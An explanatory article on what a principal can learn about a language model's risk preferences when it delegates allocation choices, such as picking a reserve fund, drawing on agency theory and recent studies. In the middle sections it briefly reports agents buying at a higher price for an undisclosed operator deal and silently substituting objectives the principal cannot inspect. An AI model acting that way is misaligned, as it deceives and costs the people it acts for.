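# Delegating allocation decisions to language models: what a principal can and cannot learn about the model's preferences from its choices

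## What a principal hands over when a language model chooses for her

A language model is an AI system that produces text using patterns it learned in training. Companies and individuals increasingly use these models as agents that compare options and then buy, book, invest or pay on someone's behalf. In economics, the principal is the person or organisation an agent acts for. An allocation decision divides money or other resources among options when no option is best in every respect. A principal who delegates this decision to a model hands over both the work of comparing the options and the authority to decide how much of one good thing to give up for another.

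Suppose a company treasurer tells a model to "choose the better fund for our reserve" and says nothing about risk. The menu, or set of options shown to the model, has two funds. Fund A has an expected return of 5% a year with a standard deviation of 10%, and Fund B has an expected return of 12% with a standard deviation of 20%. These figures come from a sample question in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026), a study of the risk attitudes of twelve models. Standard deviation measures how widely returns scatter around their average. If returns follow a bell curve, Fund A loses more than a tenth of its value in about one year in fifteen, and Fund B in about one year in seven.

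A capable model can read both funds correctly, work out those odds and explain them to her, but the odds alone don't determine which fund she should choose. If the reserve has to cover salaries next spring, a bad year in Fund B could leave the company unable to pay them. If nobody will touch the money for fifteen years, choosing Fund A gives up a great deal of growth for stability the company does not need. As Buchanan and Foster argue, no choice between conflicting ends is correct in the abstract, because only preference can settle the tradeoff.

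A Fund C with a return of 4% and a standard deviation of 15% would be what economists call a dominated option, because Fund A has a higher return and a lower standard deviation. A model that chose Fund C over Fund A would be making a mistake. Choosing either Fund A or Fund B over the other is not a mistake of this kind, so the treasurer can learn little from a test of competence about which of them the model will choose for her reserve.

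The principal's instruction leaves at least one tradeoff for the model to settle. A model's default preference is the way it settles a tradeoff when the instruction does not say how. "Preference" here means a pattern in choices and does not imply that the model wants or experiences anything.

### Utility, indifference and risk aversion

Economists describe a preference with a utility function, a rule that gives every option a number so that the chooser takes the option with the higher one. For funds, Buchanan and Foster use

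V = μ − β(μ² + σ²)

where μ is the expected return and σ the standard deviation, both in percent. The risk-aversion parameter β is the weight on risk. At β = 0 only the return counts. A positive β describes risk aversion, which means that the chooser accepts more risk only in exchange for more return. A chooser is indifferent between two options when their utilities are equal.

Suppose the treasurer's β is 0.02 and the model's is 0.005. These values are invented, but they illustrate how far apart two cautious choosers can be.

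| | β | Utility of Fund A | Utility of Fund B | Choice | Return at which Fund B would match Fund A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treasurer | 0.02 | 2.50 | 1.12 | Fund A | 15% |
| Model | 0.005 | 4.38 | 9.28 | Fund B | 6.6% |

The treasurer would require a 15% return to take on twice the standard deviation. The model's threshold is only 6.6%, and Fund B returns 12%. The choice flips at a β of about 0.017, the difference in the funds' returns (7 points) divided by the difference in their risk terms (419 points).

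Buchanan and Foster estimated values between roughly 0.003 and 0.011 for their twelve models, so all twelve are risk averse and, under this formula, favour Fund B. This treasurer needs to know how strongly a model dislikes risk, because knowing only that it does would not protect her.

She could look for that number in what the agent chooses, such as its picks across several hundred pairs of funds, or in what it says it prefers, such as its answer when she asks how much risk it would accept. A ranking she infers from its choices is called a revealed preference, and one she infers from its statements is called a stated preference, which can differ from the first.

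### The principal–agent problem and the incomplete contract

Treasurers had this difficulty with human fund managers long before they had it with software. *The Economics of Agency* (Arrow, 1984) sets out the standard account, in which an agent chooses an action that affects both himself and the principal. The principal decides beforehand how the agent's fee will depend on what she later observes.

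A principal who delegates can face two problems. The first is hidden action, where she cannot see what the agent does and cannot work it out from the result, because luck also affects the result. If a fund loses money, the manager may have been lazy, or it may have been a bad year. The second is hidden information, where the agent has seen something the principal has not. The principal may then see what the agent did without knowing whether it was the most appropriate action.

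In 1976, Jensen and Meckling called the resulting losses agency costs. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), these include what the principal spends on monitoring and what the agent spends on reassuring her. They also include a residual loss, the value lost because the agent's decisions still differ from the ones she would have made.

The classical remedy is to tie the agent's pay to outcomes. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016), written for the economics prize awarded to Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström, explains the central result that pay should depend on every outcome that carries information about what the agent did. A manager's bonus should therefore depend on her firm's share price relative to similar firms, so that it does not reward her for a rising market. But a school that pays teachers by test scores may get more test preparation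 and less of the teaching that tests don't measure, in which case a fixed salary can work better.

Pay also works only if the principal can describe what she is paying for. A complete contract would specify the agent's reward for every action in every state of the world. Nobody writes such contracts, and *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) lists the reasons. People fail to think of every circumstance, drafting takes effort, and courts cannot verify some of the facts that matter. Sometimes the parties leave a gap on purpose because they expect to know more later. Hart's answer, in the Royal Swedish Academy's summary, is that a contract must specify who has the right to decide in situations its terms don't cover. The treasurer has given that right to the model, probably without noticing.

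Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply the argument to AI. Designers train some systems with a reward function, a rule that scores behaviour, and like people drafting a contract, they can't foresee every circumstance. In a standard example they use, a robot earns reward for carrying boxes across a room. A vase appears in its path, and the robot knocks it over because the reward function has no term for vases. A human mover whose contract also doesn't mention vases would walk around it. Law and custom add an implied term about breakages to her contract, and she expects to lose money, damage her reputation or feel guilty if she ignores it.

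Implied terms only partly help the treasurer. The word "reserve" suggests caution, and a model trained on human writing may well reflect that in its choice. But careful treasurers could disagree about these two funds, so the word narrows the range of acceptable choices but still leaves more than one.

The test in agency law is whether an agent's choice was reasonable, not whether the principal would have made the same one. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) describes an agent whose principal wants a document delivered by 10 a.m. for at most $100. One carrier charges $95 and another $75. An agent who picks the more expensive one because he trusts it more has probably acted within his implied authority, which covers what he could reasonably understand the task to require.

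### What changes when the agent is a language model

Nobody pays the model, and Kolt (2025) argues in *Governing AI Agents* that profit shares and penalties work by harnessing self-interest, which AI agents arguably lack. It might be possible to build self-interest into them, but that would recreate the conflict of interest that pay is meant to solve. Kolt adds that AI agents often do harm through incompetence, whereas human agents do it through disloyalty. The treasurer's case fits neither description, because even a perfectly competent model with no stake in the outcome has to choose where to put her money.

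Some recent work suggests that incentives can affect a model's choices. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) argues that a contract is an incentive only if the agent's behaviour can respond to it, so the designer should measure the response. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) reviews experiments in which models did change their behaviour with the terms of a contract or with what others could observe. In one of them, a shopping task by Phelps and Ranson, a model's earlier training could override what the user wanted. A bonus promised in the prompt may therefore shift a model's choice, but it would do so as one more piece of text, and the treasurer cannot use a theory of self-interest to predict the direction.

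The model's objective comes from training, and Riedl and Desai describe the usual stages. A developer first trains the model to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents. The developer then fine-tunes the model, which means training it further to change its weights towards a chosen objective. Fine-tuning teaches it to imitate preferred answers and to produce answers that score well with an automated judge. The usual criteria are helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. None of these specifies how much risk to accept for a higher expected return, so a model can leave training with a risk attitude that nobody chose.

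Authors disagree about whether this amounts to a conflict of interest. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* holds that an artificial agent has no interests of its own, and attributes the problem to objectives that nobody can write down completely and to sources, such as a seller's web page, that the principal never sees. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix 2026) also finds no inherent values in the machine, but notes that an incomplete objective is enough to make its aims diverge from the principal's. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield go further and treat any such divergence as a strategic contest in which each side does well by its own measure at the other's expense. The label matters little for the reserve, because the money goes to Fund B either way.

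The model's maker and the firm that runs it do have interests. Riedl and Desai imagine a user who wants an item for under $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and buys at $450 because the company behind the agent has a deal with that seller. The user may never learn of the cheaper offer. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, use the term "shadow principals" for developers, platforms and advertisers who may influence an agent this way. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) also considers hidden action, where whoever runs the agent privately decides which model to run and how much computation to use. Payment can influence that party's choices, since a provider cares about money even if its model does not.

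One advantage of delegating to a model instead of a human manager is that the principal can test it repeatedly. A manager asked the same question a thousand times would remember his earlier answers and guess what she was after. She can start a model afresh for every question, swap the order of the funds, change one figure and ask again. Buchanan and Foster did this with commercial models, repeating most questions 20 to 50 times in separate sessions. Testing on that scale fills much of the role that pay has in the classical theory.

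### How a model produces a choice

Repetition matters because a model can answer the same question differently each time. A language model writes in tokens, units of text that may be a word, part of a word or a single letter. Before each token it computes a score, the logit, for every token it could produce next. A fixed rule turns the scores into probabilities, and the software draws one token at random according to them. If the treasurer requires a one-letter answer and only "A" and "B" are possible, the probability of "B" is

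P(B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u_B − u_A)/τ))

where u_A and u_B are the two logits and τ is the temperature, a setting that makes the output more or less random. Suppose the logit for "B" is one unit higher. At a temperature of 1 the model answers "B" about 73% of the time. At 0.5 the share rises to 88%, and at 2 it falls to 62%. The underlying scores are the same in all three cases.

A treasurer who asks once at a temperature of 1 therefore has about a one in four chance of seeing "A" from a model that leans towards "B". She can estimate the lean by asking many times and counting the answers, or read it directly from the logits if the developer has published the model's weights.

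### Three gaps

What the treasurer lacks falls into three parts, and filling one of them does not fill the others.

A principal cannot put her preference fully into words. Arrow listed the costs of a detailed contract as stating it, understanding it, and checking which of its terms apply. Few treasurers could give their β to three decimal places, and "low risk" means different things to different people. Instructions also reflect their writer, perhaps more than the writer realises. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) summarises an experiment by Imas and colleagues in which people wrote prompts for negotiating agents, and the results varied more than in negotiations between humans.

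She does not know the model's default, and her guess is likely to be poor. He, Shorrer and Xia (2025), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, asked 300 Americans to make nine economic decisions and then to predict what OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model from 2024, would choose for a human user. Accurate predictions earned a bonus. Two of the tasks were gambles:

| Task | People's average wager | Their average prediction for the model | The model's average wager |
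|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens to wager, 35% chance of receiving three times the wager | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| 200 tokens to wager, 50% chance of receiving 2.5 times the wager | 92 | 97 | 123 |

The model took less risk than people in one gamble and more in the other, so no simple rule such as "assume it is careful" would have corrected the predictions. In all nine tasks, the average prediction was much closer to people's choices than to the model's. People who took more risk themselves also expected more risk from the model. He and colleagues found no sign that experience with AI improved the predictions. Newer models may behave more as people expect, but He and colleagues think people will keep projecting their own tastes onto models, since this habit does not depend on what the model does.

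Projecting her own taste onto a language model leads a principal to underestimate the loss from delegating. In a simple theoretical model by He and colleagues, this loss grows with the square of the distance between her ideal choice and the language model's. If she projects a share ρ of her own unusual taste onto the language model, she expects only (1 − ρ)² of the true loss. The two gambles gave values of ρ around 0.4, so she would expect about 36% of the true loss and would delegate decisions she ought to keep.

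Finally, she does not know whether the default is stable enough to count as a preference. Suppose the model picks Fund B, then picks Fund A when she lists the funds in the opposite order. She cannot learn how it weighs risk from either answer, and a more precise estimate from either list would only measure the effect of the order. Buchanan and Foster's central doubt is about this stability, since a model can reason well and still choose in ways that reveal no stable preference. She could measure an unknown default if it were stable, but if it shifts with how the options are laid out, there may be no single number to find.

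To close these gaps, the principal first looks for tradeoffs that her instruction leaves open. She then works out what she could learn from an unlimited number of the model's choices. Next, she tests whether its choices are consistent, estimates the preference behind them and compares it with the model's description of itself. A result from one menu of funds may not carry over, so she repeats the test with other wordings, with reasoning switched on and in other kinds of decision. She can then change the model's preference and test it again, and limit its discretion, for instance to a delegation set, which is a list of choices it may make without asking.

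## Writing the instruction and finding what it leaves open

The treasurer who asked for "the better fund for our reserve" cannot call Fund B the wrong choice until she knows which fund she would have picked. She needs a target, meaning a record of how she would settle the tradeoffs the model will face. She should write it before she sees any of the model's answers, because a fluent argument for Fund B could change her mind about what she wanted. If a board shares responsibility for the reserve, each member should separately record how they would settle those tradeoffs, and the board should resolve any differences before anyone tests the model.

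### Listing the conflicts

A principal writing the instruction first identifies the attributes on which real options differ. Funds differ in expected return and standard deviation, but also in fees, how much notice they require for a withdrawal, and how much of the money a single bank would hold.

Leaving an attribute off the list can harm the principal. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* analyses a principal who cares about several features of the world but gives an agent an objective that mentions only some of them. Resources are limited, so more of one feature can mean less of another. The paper derives the conditions under which an agent that keeps optimising the incomplete objective can leave the principal arbitrarily badly off. In the treasurer's case, an instruction that covers return and risk but omits access to the money would let the model lock the reserve away for a slightly higher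 return.

In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) compiled a similar list for three commercial tasks, including travel advice. They collected requirements from existing prompts, from brainstorming about how each task could fail, and from mistakes in actual outputs. Human annotators then picked out the important ones. The treasurer could do the same with her company's investment policy, a list of ways a reserve could fail the company, and a few trial runs on funds she won't use in the later tests.

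Next she writes pairs of options in which two attributes conflict and everything else is equal. Four attributes give six conflicts and ten give 45, so she will have to concentrate on the ones that could cost her money. She should try small and large differences, since she may accept a small increase in risk but refuse a large one. She should also include one pair with a dominated option as a check. The answers below are invented to fit the treasurer's earlier β of 0.02.

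| Conflict | Option 1 | Option 2 | Her answer | Does "the better fund for our reserve" settle it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return against risk, large step | 5% return, 10% standard deviation | 12% return, 20% standard deviation | Option 1 | No |
| Return against risk, small step | 5% return, 10% standard deviation | 7% return, 12% standard deviation | Option 2 | No |
| Return against access, equal risk | 5% return, money available any day | 6% return, 90 days' notice | Option 1 | Partly. "Reserve" suggests access but not how much return to give up for it |
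| None, because Option 2 is dominated | 5% return, 10% standard deviation | 4% return, 15% standard deviation | Option 1 | Yes |

To fill in the last column, she can give the instruction and the pairs to a colleague who hasn't seen her answers. The colleague marks a pair as an open tradeoff if two sensible treasurers could write that instruction and still disagree about the pair.

Adding "be cautious" to the instruction would not be enough, because she refuses the extra risk in one of the two risk pairs and accepts it in the other. Under the formula for V, these two answers place her β between about 0.017 and 0.029.

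She might write a stricter instruction: "Choose the highest expected return among funds with a standard deviation of at most 12%." This reproduces her answers to the three pairs that vary risk, but it also sends the money to the fund that requires 90 days' notice, so she adds a limit on notice.

The new instruction leaves much less open, but it can still be wrong. It would reject a fund with a 20% return and a 13% standard deviation, even though this treasurer would much prefer that fund to Fund A. A fixed limit may not make the tradeoff the way she would. She can only discover this by testing the instruction on pairs she didn't use to write it, so she should set aside some of her answered pairs for that test.

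### Consistent answers from an incomplete instruction

The principal could find the gaps more quickly by asking the model the same question twenty times and treating any disagreement among the answers as a sign that the instruction leaves something open. Some programming tools already work this way, generating several programs from one description, running them, and asking the user a question if the programs behave differently.

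In *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, Richter and Papadakis (2026) tested the assumption behind these tools by giving three models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, programming tasks with ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory descriptions. In one ambiguous task, the model had to find the maximum value in a list of whole numbers, decimals and text. Every time, Claude returned the largest number, whether whole or decimal, but the task's author had wanted the largest whole number.

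When given deliberately flawed versions of a set of 378 short problems, the models wrote ten programs with indistinguishable behaviour in 50% to 73% of cases. All ten programs agreed and were wrong on about a tenth of tasks with the original descriptions, compared with 23% to 55% with the flawed ones.

Disagreement was still informative when it occurred. Simulated clarifying questions raised one model's success rate on the ambiguous problems from 36% to 51%, compared with 76% on the original descriptions. A treasurer who sees the model switch between funds therefore has reason to look for a gap in her instruction. But if it picks Fund B twenty times out of twenty, she learns that its default is strong for this pair, but very little about whether her instruction required that choice.

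Repeating the question more times doesn't solve this. By Richter and Papadakis's calculation, about 300 identical answers would let the treasurer say with 95% confidence that the model gives a different answer less than 1% of the time. She would still have learned only about the model, because two treasurers with opposite tastes would get the same 300 answers from the same instruction.

Comparing models from different developers can expose some of these gaps. *Investor risk profiles of large language models* (2026) reports that GPT's answers to a questionnaire gave a moderately aggressive profile, Gemini's a moderate one and Llama's a more conservative one. If such models choose different funds under the treasurer's instruction, the instruction probably left the choice open. If they choose the same fund, the instruction may still have left the choice open, because models can share a default.

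The same questionnaire shows that a principal can fill a gap in her instruction without meaning to. The models gave higher risk scores when the assigned investor was young or wealthy, and much lower ones when the investor had no experience. A treasurer who mentions in passing that her company is new and well funded may therefore change the model's attitude to risk. She should test her instruction with and without such details.

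Some gaps in an instruction do no harm because the model's default already matches what the principal wants. Yang and colleagues left out half of their requirements at a time and measured how often the outputs met the omitted ones anyway. In 41% of cases, the models satisfied an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. The share was highest for formatting requirements, at 71%, and lowest for requirements that apply only under certain conditions, at 23%. Many of a treasurer's most important requirements are conditional, such as keeping the money accessible if a loan repayment falls due within three months.

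A default that matches what the principal wants can also disappear when the developer updates the model. Across updates of GPT-4o and Llama 3, accuracy fell by more than 20% on about 6% of unstated requirements, nearly twice the rate for stated ones. One GPT-4o update made the model 48% less likely to produce text that readers could skim, even though the prompts had not changed.

Stating everything also has a drawback. As Yang and colleagues added more requirements, accuracy on the stated ones fell by as much as 19%. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the exact rates will differ for current ones. Still, the treasurer should focus her instruction on tradeoffs where the default differs from her target or where an error would be expensive. Where the default already matches her target, she can keep the instruction short, but she should keep the pair in her test set and run it again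 after each update.

### How much a written instruction adds

In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) measured how much of a person's preference reaches an agent. They recruited American adults online in early 2026 and analysed data from 267 of them, after excluding six whose instructions were uninformative and 23 who pasted in text.

Each person first chose one lottery (a gamble with known prizes and probabilities) from each of 13 pairs. The screen also showed summary figures such as the average payment. Each person then wrote a prompt telling an AI agent how to choose for them, and they could consult their earlier choices while writing it. In the next part, they chose for themselves in 13 new, similar pairs.

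Ellis and Huang built two agents for each person on Claude Opus 4.5. One agent received the person's 13 earlier choices, and the other received only the prompt that person wrote. Both then predicted the person's choices in the new pairs. The bonus could depend on an agent's decision, so people had a reason to write a useful prompt. They did not know that their new choices would be used to score the agents, so they had one less reason to make those choices match their prompt.

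| What the prediction used | Share of new choices matched |
|---|---|
| No information about the person | 65% |
| The person's choices in two easy pairs | 68% |
| The person's own prompt | 71% |
| A prompt Claude wrote from the person's 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |
| A standard economic model of risk aversion, fitted to the 13 choices | 75% |

Both the person's prompt and the full record of choices improved only slightly on an agent given no information about the person. The prompt raised accuracy by six percentage points, which is less than one extra correct choice in 13. The record of choices raised it by nine points, or a little over one extra correct choice in 13. The three-point difference between them is statistically clear.

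The 65% comes from Claude's default, helped by a few pairs on which nearly everyone agrees. A principal whose agent agrees with her two times in three might credit her instruction, though an agent without one would have done about as well. She should therefore run her test pairs twice, once with her instruction and once with a bare request to choose, and subtract the second score from the first to find what her instruction contributed.

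A few choices can work as well as a prompt if the pairs are well chosen. Two choices matched the prompt's performance when they came from the harder pairs, or from pairs designed to reveal departures from standard theory. Two choices from easy pairs did not, because almost everyone took the plainly better option. The treasurer's answer to the pair with the dominated fund reveals equally little about her attitude to risk.

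Ellis and Huang attribute most of the gap to people struggling to put their preferences into words. The prompts Claude wrote from the same choices performed about as well as the choices themselves, so the information could be expressed in writing. Claude's prompts averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for people's. The words "expected" and "value" were seven times as frequent in Claude's prompts, while "highest" and "chance" were five times as frequent in people's.

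The quality of a draft depends on the model that writes it. When Ellis and Huang repeated the analysis with GPT-5.4, it reached only 71% with prompts it had written, no better than with people's own, and 74% with Claude's. A treasurer can ask a model to draft her instruction from her answers, but she should score the draft on the pairs she set aside. A draft that relies on expected value may also introduce an attitude to risk that she doesn't share.

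### Who gains from showing choices

The averages conceal large differences between people. The agent that saw choices did better for 46% of the subjects, the agent that saw the prompt did better for 28%, and the two tied for the rest.

Part of the difference arises because people depart from expected utility theory, in which a chooser weighs the utility of each prize by its probability. Many people prefer a sure $30 to an 80% chance of $40, but prefer a 20% chance of $40 to a 25% chance of $30. The second choice divides both probabilities in the first by four, which does not change which option has the higher expected utility. The theory therefore implies that anyone who prefers the $30 in one case should prefer it in the other.

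Ellis and Huang's pairs gave each person four opportunities to show a reversal of this general kind. For people who showed none, choices and prompts worked about equally well. Each reversal lowered the match rate by about 4.1 points for the agent given the prompt and 2.6 for the agent given the choices. One explanation is that people who show reversals have more to describe. Someone who cares especially about certainty has to explain that in addition to her general attitude to risk, while her choices already reflect both.

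People could not tell which method suited them. Ellis and Huang asked each subject which of the two agents should act for them. Excluding ties, 56% picked the one that did better, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. Most people picked the agent they expected to do at least as well, so the problem was their expectations. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) found a similar mismatch among 243 people in three-person bargaining games, who preferred a form of AI help that was not the best-performing one. The treasurer should use the held-back pairs to decide between her instruction and her choices, because her confidence in either one is poor evidence.

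### The same goal in different words

People in Ellis and Huang's experiment wanted different things. Bargaining experiments can give everyone the same goal, so any remaining variation must come from something else. In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra asked people to write instructions for AI agents that would negotiate the price of a used car. Each participant wrote one set for a buyer and another for a seller.

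The seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, which left a surplus of $4,000 to divide. If they failed to agree, neither side got any of it. Each participant's bonus rose with the surplus their agents won, so all participants had the same financial incentive. Participants saw examples of good and bad prompts and could run as many simulated negotiations as they liked before submitting.

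The outcomes still varied widely, with clusters at an even split and at zero. *Human Heterogeneity in Agentic Markets*, a summary by eLLMo, a company that sells simulated buyers, reports 16.5% more variance than in negotiations between people. It also reports that even splits made up 14% of deals between agents, compared with about 35% between people. eLLMo has a commercial interest in showing that prompts matter, but the paper's own abstract also reports that outcomes were, if anything, more dispersed with agents.

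Randomness in the models' outputs explains little of this spread. According to notes on a talk by Imas, which Bronevetsky (2026) published under the same title, the individuals behind the agents account for 73% of the variation. Measured characteristics such as personality and demographics explained about 17%, according to the slides by Imas and colleagues, while a numerical representation of the prompts' text explained 63%. These figures overlap, so they cannot be added together. The agents never saw their principals' characteristics, so those characteristics could affect the results only through the wording of the prompts. Changing the model made little difference.

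*Agentic Interactions* uses the term "machine fluency" for a person's ability to instruct an agent so that it pursues her goal effectively. People differed considerably in this ability, even with an unambiguous goal and unlimited practice. A treasurer who knows exactly what she wants may therefore write an instruction that fails to achieve it.

"Get me as much money as possible" also leaves open how much risk of losing the deal to accept for a better price. A seller's agent that holds out for $21,500 may get a better price or lose the deal. Bronevetsky's notes describe the bad prompts as sets of strict limits, such as a maximum price, and the good ones as full accounts of the goals and the negotiating strategy. A price limit, like the treasurer's 12% cap on standard deviation, rules out some options without specifying how to choose among the rest.

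Imas and colleagues use the term "specification hazard" for the danger that the agent fills such gaps with an objective the principal cannot inspect. In eLLMo's example, an agent told to get the best deal possible might act as though its task were to avoid conflict or to finish in the fewest rounds, and the principal may not notice until the deal is done. The treasurer's model might similarly read "better fund" as the fund with the better recent record. She can detect this if her pairs include a fund with a good recent record and a low expected return.

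### When past choices are mistakes

Ellis and Huang's results favour showing an agent someone's choices over describing that person's preferences. But they counted a match whenever the agent predicted what the person went on to choose, even if that choice was a mistake, and this limitation matters for delegation. They acknowledge that choices may not reveal what people truly want, for example when someone gives too much weight to immediate rewards or chooses what looks respectable.

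The economist Maurice Allais, who in 1953 made famous the kind of reversal seen between the sure $30 and the chance of $40, considered such reversals reasonable. Leonard Savage, a founder of modern decision theory, made a similar pair of choices himself and decided on reflection that he had been wrong. If Allais was right, an agent that reproduces a person's reversals serves her well. On Savage's view, some of the advantage of showing choices may consist of repeating errors she would correct if someone pointed them out.

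The same question arises with a company's records. Suppose the treasurer left the reserve in a current account for three years because she was too busy to move it. An agent that sees only the record would infer that she was extremely averse to risk. It would make a similar error if a lender's rules, since expired, had barred her from riskier funds.

Written instructions can correct for this. The treasurer can state that the old rules no longer apply, cover a situation that has never arisen, or set out a policy she wants to adopt even though her habits have been different. A board can also read and approve the instructions. But a person's own words may leave out most of what distinguishes her from anyone else, as Ellis and Huang's subjects showed.

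An interview can bring out preferences that a person would omit when writing instructions alone. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, where Claude agents traded goods for volunteers, Claude first interviewed each person about what they wanted to buy and sell, their prices and their preferred style of negotiation. The answers became the agent's instructions. An interview depends on the person having an answer. If the treasurer doesn't know what a 20% standard deviation would mean for the payroll, she should see the likely losses in dollars before anyone records her preference.

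She can also include an example choice in the instruction. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) conveyed risk neutrality to models with the sentence "You would pay $5 for a coin toss worth $0 or $10." Such descriptions changed behaviour strongly, sometimes where they should have had no effect. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so a bidder who knows what the item is worth to her should bid exactly that, whatever her attitude to risk. Yet the risk-averse description increased underbidding, and the risk-seeking one made Claude bid far too much. An example that corrects the model's choice of funds could therefore distort another task that uses the same prompt, so the treasurer should include some pairs where her instruction should change nothing.

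If the treasurer supplies both a written policy and past choices, she also has to say which one prevails. Ellis and Huang gave agents a prompt and a set of past choices that pointed to different lotteries. Claude followed the prompt in 67% of these conflicts and GPT-5.4 in 49%. They suggest that the two companies' training methods explain the difference, but they did not test this by varying the training. The same file of instructions and examples could therefore lead to different purchases if the treasurer switched to another company's model.

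The safest target is a set of choices that she has reviewed. She asks whether she would make each of her past decisions, and give each of her answers to the pairs, again with what she knows now. She removes decisions that came from neglect or from rules that no longer apply. Where two answers conflict, she compares them and either changes one or writes down why both should stand. She then judges the model against the reviewed choices, and later uses them to fine-tune it if she decides to change its preference.

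## What a set of choices can and cannot identify

The treasurer now has a reviewed record of her own choices and can start collecting the model's. Before she pays for thousands of answers, she should work out what she could learn from an unlimited number of them. Economists say a preference is identified if unlimited data would single it out from the other candidates. If the model's preference isn't identified, repeating the same questions won't help, and she has to ask different questions or make an assumption.

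### Three menus worked by hand

If each fund is written as (μ, σ), Fund A is (5, 10) and Fund B is (12, 20). Under the formula V = μ − β(μ² + σ²), the choice between them flips where β equals the difference in return divided by the difference in the risk term, μ² + σ². The same calculation works for any pair. For (6, 20) and (10, 40), the risk terms are 36 + 400 = 436 and 100 + 1,600 = 1,700. The riskier fund's return is 4 points higher and its risk term is 1,264 higher, so it has the higher V if β is below 4/1,264.

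| Menu | Extra return | Extra risk term | The riskier fund wins if β is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 10) or (12, 20) | 7 | 419 | 0.0167 |
| (6, 20) or (10, 40) | 4 | 1,264 | 0.0032 |
| (6, 20) or (12, 35) | 6 | 933 | 0.0064 |

Each choice shows only whether β is above or below a threshold. If the model picks Fund B over Fund A, its β is below 0.0167. Models with a β of 0.002, 0.005 and 0.010 would all pick Fund B, so this menu cannot distinguish them, however many times the treasurer repeats it.

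The other two menus do separate them. A model with a β of 0.002 chooses the riskier fund in both. At 0.005 it chooses (12, 35) but not (10, 40), and at 0.010 it chooses neither. A model that chooses (12, 35) but not (10, 40) must have a β between 0.0032 and 0.0064. To narrow this range, the treasurer could offer (6, 20) against (10, 34), which has a threshold of about 0.0049.

Three menus allow eight patterns of answers, but only four fit the formula. A model that accepted (10, 40) but refused (12, 20) would need a β both below 0.0032 and above 0.0167, so if the principal saw that pattern, she could conclude that no single β explains the choices.

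Choices that fit the formula do not show that the model follows it. Suppose the model divides each fund's return by its standard deviation and picks the higher ratio, a common way to compare investments. Fund B beats Fund A by 0.60 to 0.50, (6, 20) beats (10, 40) by 0.30 to 0.25, and (12, 35) beats (6, 20) by 0.34 to 0.30. A model with a β of 0.005 would make the same choices.

The ratio rule picks (2, 5) over (6, 20), by 0.40 to 0.30, while the formula picks (6, 20) for any β below 0.0098. One more menu would distinguish the two rules, but the treasurer would only think of adding it if she had already considered the ratio rule.

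### What repeated answers add

Fund B's utility exceeds Fund A's by 4.9 units for a model with a β of 0.005, but by only 2.8 units for a model with a β of 0.010. A principal cannot detect this difference from a single answer, but may be able to detect it from how often the model picks each fund, because a language model draws its answers at random.

Buchanan and Foster prove that softmax, the rule that turns a model's logits into probabilities, is identical to the conditional logit, a model of choice that the economist Daniel McFadden developed in the early 1970s. It belongs to a family called random utility models. The chooser's utility for each option has a systematic part and a random part, and she takes the option with the higher total. For a language model, the logit u is the systematic part, and the random part is the temperature τ multiplied by a random draw ε:

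U_A = u_A + τε_A and U_B = u_B + τε_B

The draws are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, in which the chance of a draw below x is exp(−e^(−x)). Write d for (u_B − u_A)/τ. The model answers "B" when ε_A is below ε_B + d. If ε_B equals x, the chance of this is exp(−e^(−(x + d))). Averaging over every possible x, with the substitution t = e^(−x), gives

P(B) = ∫₀^∞ exp(−t(1 + e^(−d))) dt = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

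The software uses this formula to draw an answer, with the logits as utilities and the temperature setting the size of the noise. An economist studying people has to assume a distribution for the noise and infer the utilities from choices. With a language model, the software determines the distribution, and anyone with the published weights can compute the logits directly.

To connect the logits to risk, Buchanan and Foster assume that the gap between two logits equals κ times the gap in V. The scale κ measures how strongly a difference in utility moves the logits. Write Δμ for the riskier fund's extra return and ΔR for its extra risk term. The log odds, meaning the logarithm of the share of answers that pick the riskier fund divided by the share that pick the safer one, are then

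log odds = (κ/τ) × (Δμ − βΔR)

For a model with a β of 0.005, this gives the following shares of answers for the riskier fund:

| Scale and temperature | (12, 20) over (5, 10) | (10, 40) over (6, 20) | (12, 35) over (6, 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| κ = 0.4, τ = 1 | 88% | 28% | 63% |
| κ = 0.8, τ = 2 | 88% | 28% | 63% |
| κ = 0.8, τ = 1 | 98% | 14% | 74% |

The treasurer can recover β from two of these shares without knowing κ or τ. At 28% and 63%, the log odds in the last two menus are −0.928 and 0.534. Dividing one by the other cancels κ/τ and leaves

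(4 − 1,264β) / (6 − 933β) = −1.74

The solution is β = 0.005, and substituting it back into either menu gives κ/τ = 0.4. A share from one menu would not be enough to identify β and κ/τ, because 63% in the last menu also fits β = 0.003 with κ/τ = 0.17. Two menus with the same threshold would not be enough either, because the ratio of their log odds is the same for every β.

The treasurer cannot separate κ from τ in this way. The first two rows of the table describe different models at different temperatures that produce identical shares in every possible menu. If the provider does not disclose the temperature, she cannot tell whether an indecisive model responds weakly to utility or runs at a high temperature. If she knows τ, she can multiply it by her estimate of κ/τ to estimate κ. She needs only the ratio to predict choices at the current temperature.

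Some randomness in the model's choices helps the principal measure β. As the temperature approaches zero, the model always gives the answer with the higher logit, and she can again learn only which side of each threshold β is on.

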